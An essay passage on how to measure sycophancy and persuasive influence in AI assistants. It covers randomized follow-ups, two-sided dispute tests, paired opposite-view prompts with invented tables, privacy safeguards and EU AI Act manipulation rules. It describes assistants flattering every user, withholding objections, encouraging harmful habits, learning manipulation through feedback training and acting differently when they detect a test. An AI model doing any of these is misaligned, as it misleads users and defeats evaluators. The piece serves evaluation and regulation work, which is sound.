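Delayed questions are more informative when users are randomly assigned to different versions of the assistant. The company can then ask about results, such as whether a user and her sister are speaking again, instead of asking about the assistant. If fewer people reconcile after using one version, the company can see the difference even if every user blames her sister. This would have helped the students who blamed their own questions for a sycophantic chatbot's poor results.

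Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, so there are real decisions to follow up. The main drawback is the delay, because the company may have replaced the model by the time six months of results arrive.

### Judges who hear both sides

Outside judges can assess advice about personal conflicts without waiting for the consequences. They have no stake in the quarrel. Experiments with the Social Sycophancy Scale also suggest that readers can usually recognize obvious sycophancy in someone else's conversation when asked to look for it.

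But a one-sided story can mislead outsiders too. Cheng and colleagues compared AI models' verdicts with those of Reddit users, who had mostly the poster's own account to go on. If a poster leaves out that he broke a promise first, the Reddit users may take his side for the same reason the assistant does.

A stronger test would recruit both people in a dispute, such as two flatmates who disagree about cleaning. Each would write an account of the dispute, and the assistant would advise each of them separately. Some judges would read one account and others would read both. All of them would then say who was more in the right. Suppose the results were as follows.

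| Who decides | How often they side with the writer |
|---|---|
| Assistant, reading one account | 80% |
| Judges, reading one account | 60% |
| Judges, reading both accounts | 50% |

Missing information would explain the 10-point gap between the two groups of judges. The further 20 points would come from the assistant favouring the writer more than people with the same information do.

The test can reveal a problem even without the judges. Each dispute appears twice, once from each side, so an assistant that sides with the writer 80 percent of the time must tell each flatmate that she is right in at least 60 percent of disputes. Neither flatmate could discover this from her own conversation.

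Judges are expensive, and they may share a prejudice that averaging their judgments won't remove. They can assess whether the advice was fair but not whether it changed anyone's mind. In real disputes, they would also read about someone who never agreed to take part.

### The same question from opposite sides

The same idea works for opinions and requires no participants. A tester writes two versions of a question that differ only in the view the user expresses, such as "I support the car ban. Is it a good idea?" and "I oppose the car ban. Is it a good idea?" The tester then scores each answer from 0 to 100 on how far it favours the ban.

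| Invented assistant | Answer to supporter | Answer to opponent | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everyone | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Always favours the ban | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The difference between the answers measures sycophancy, and their average measures a slant that every user receives. A tester needs both, since an assistant that always favours the ban would pass a test for sycophancy alone. If the evidence clearly supports one side, the assistant should tell both users so, which means an average of 50 is not the right target for every question.

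Testers can look for omissions in the same way. If the assistant mentions disabled residents in 90 percent of its answers to opponents but 30 percent of its answers to supporters, it is withholding an objection from the people who most need to hear it. A supporter who reads one answer cannot see this pattern.

These tests are cheap enough to run on thousands of questions before every release. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with user profiles suggests that information about the user affects a model's answers. But a test can miss sycophancy towards people it doesn't represent, such as the 2 percent of simulated users whose harmful habits an assistant learned to encourage. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The tests measure only what the assistant writes, so researchers still need to run experiments with people to learn which differences matter.

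### Privacy and the risk of helping persuasion

Many people would find it intrusive if an assistant asked for their views on immigration when they wanted help with a letter. Their answers would also create a record of their political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

Using paid volunteers who know they are in a study avoids much of this problem, though they may be less typical of users. A company studying its own customers could ask each person about only one topic and add random noise to each answer before storing it. The noise hides individual opinions but mostly cancels out in a group's average. In the earlier example, people's changes had a standard deviation of 15 points. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 20 points raises the combined standard deviation to √(15² + 20²) = 25 points, so the company would need about 3,280 people in each group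 instead of 1,180.

A more serious objection is that the results could help a company make its assistant more persuasive. An experiment that shows which version changes opinions least also shows which changes them most, and the company could train its next model on that result. Noise would not prevent this, because the company needs only the averages. Hiding people's starting opinions might not help much either. According to Akbulut and colleagues, earlier research on political persuasion found that tailoring arguments to people's initial attitudes had a small effect compared with changing the model, its training or its instructions.

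One solution is for an outside evaluator to run the experiments and keep the detailed results confidential. The company would learn whether a version of the assistant exceeded an agreed limit, but not which answers were most persuasive. Without those details, the company would find it harder to fix a problem, so the evaluator might have to release some examples. Refusing to measure influence would not prevent the abuse, because a company that wants to persuade people can run its own experiments in private.

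### European Union rules on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
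- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition depends on the same kind of comparison as measured influence, but of decisions instead of beliefs. In the Commission's view, an informed decision also requires understanding how the system might affect one's own behaviour. The experiments suggest that people often lack this understanding.

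The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's ban on manipulation as targeting manipulation that happens "without the individual noticing". Under the European Commission's broader reading, the ban can cover manipulation that people notice but can't resist, as well as subliminal techniques that work without their awareness. A company therefore can't escape the ban simply by showing that users knew what was happening.

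The manipulation also doesn't have to be intentional. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they exploit weaknesses in training on human feedback. But it excludes minor influences and lawful persuasion, as well as incidental behaviour if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A chatbot that shifted people's views on a car ban by a few points would probably be legal, but one that manipulated patients into abandoning necessary treatment might not be.

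National authorities can legally enforce the rules even if no victim noticed the manipulation. They can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, whether or not it affected them. A researcher who found manipulation in an experiment could therefore report it. The Commission also cites EU consumer law as a useful guide. Under that law, authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it distorted a particular person's behaviour.

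This suits evidence from experiments, which can show that an assistant changed many decisions without identifying whose. But authorities still need a reason to investigate, and if they wait for complaints, they will hear mostly about manipulation that users recognized. Someone seeking compensation is in a harder position, because she must first suspect that the assistant caused her loss.

A separate code of practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can voluntarily follow it to meet their obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.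 It emphasises long conversations and influence that people "cannot reasonably detect".

Companies that sign the code agree to assess these risks before release and to keep monitoring them afterwards. The code's examples of sound testing include large enough samples and adequate statistical power, which a held-out experiment can provide, unlike a count of complaints. But the code doesn't specifically require experiments on users' beliefs. Because the definition uses the word "strategic", a company could also argue that it excludes ordinary sycophancy, in which the assistant is not pursuing any aim.

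### What user reports are still good for

Users are still a good source of information about errors they can check and sudden changes in an assistant's behaviour. Their complaints can also suggest what to test. If several people report that an assistant praised a dangerous diet, a developer can ask the assistant about that diet, once as an enthusiast and once as a sceptic, and see whether it agrees both times.

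Users' reports are also essential for finding out which influences they want. An experiment might show that an assistant makes smokers 9 points more willing to quit, but it can't show whether they welcome this. A company could ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, then measure whether the assistant stays within those limits, so that users wouldn't have to detect its influence themselves.
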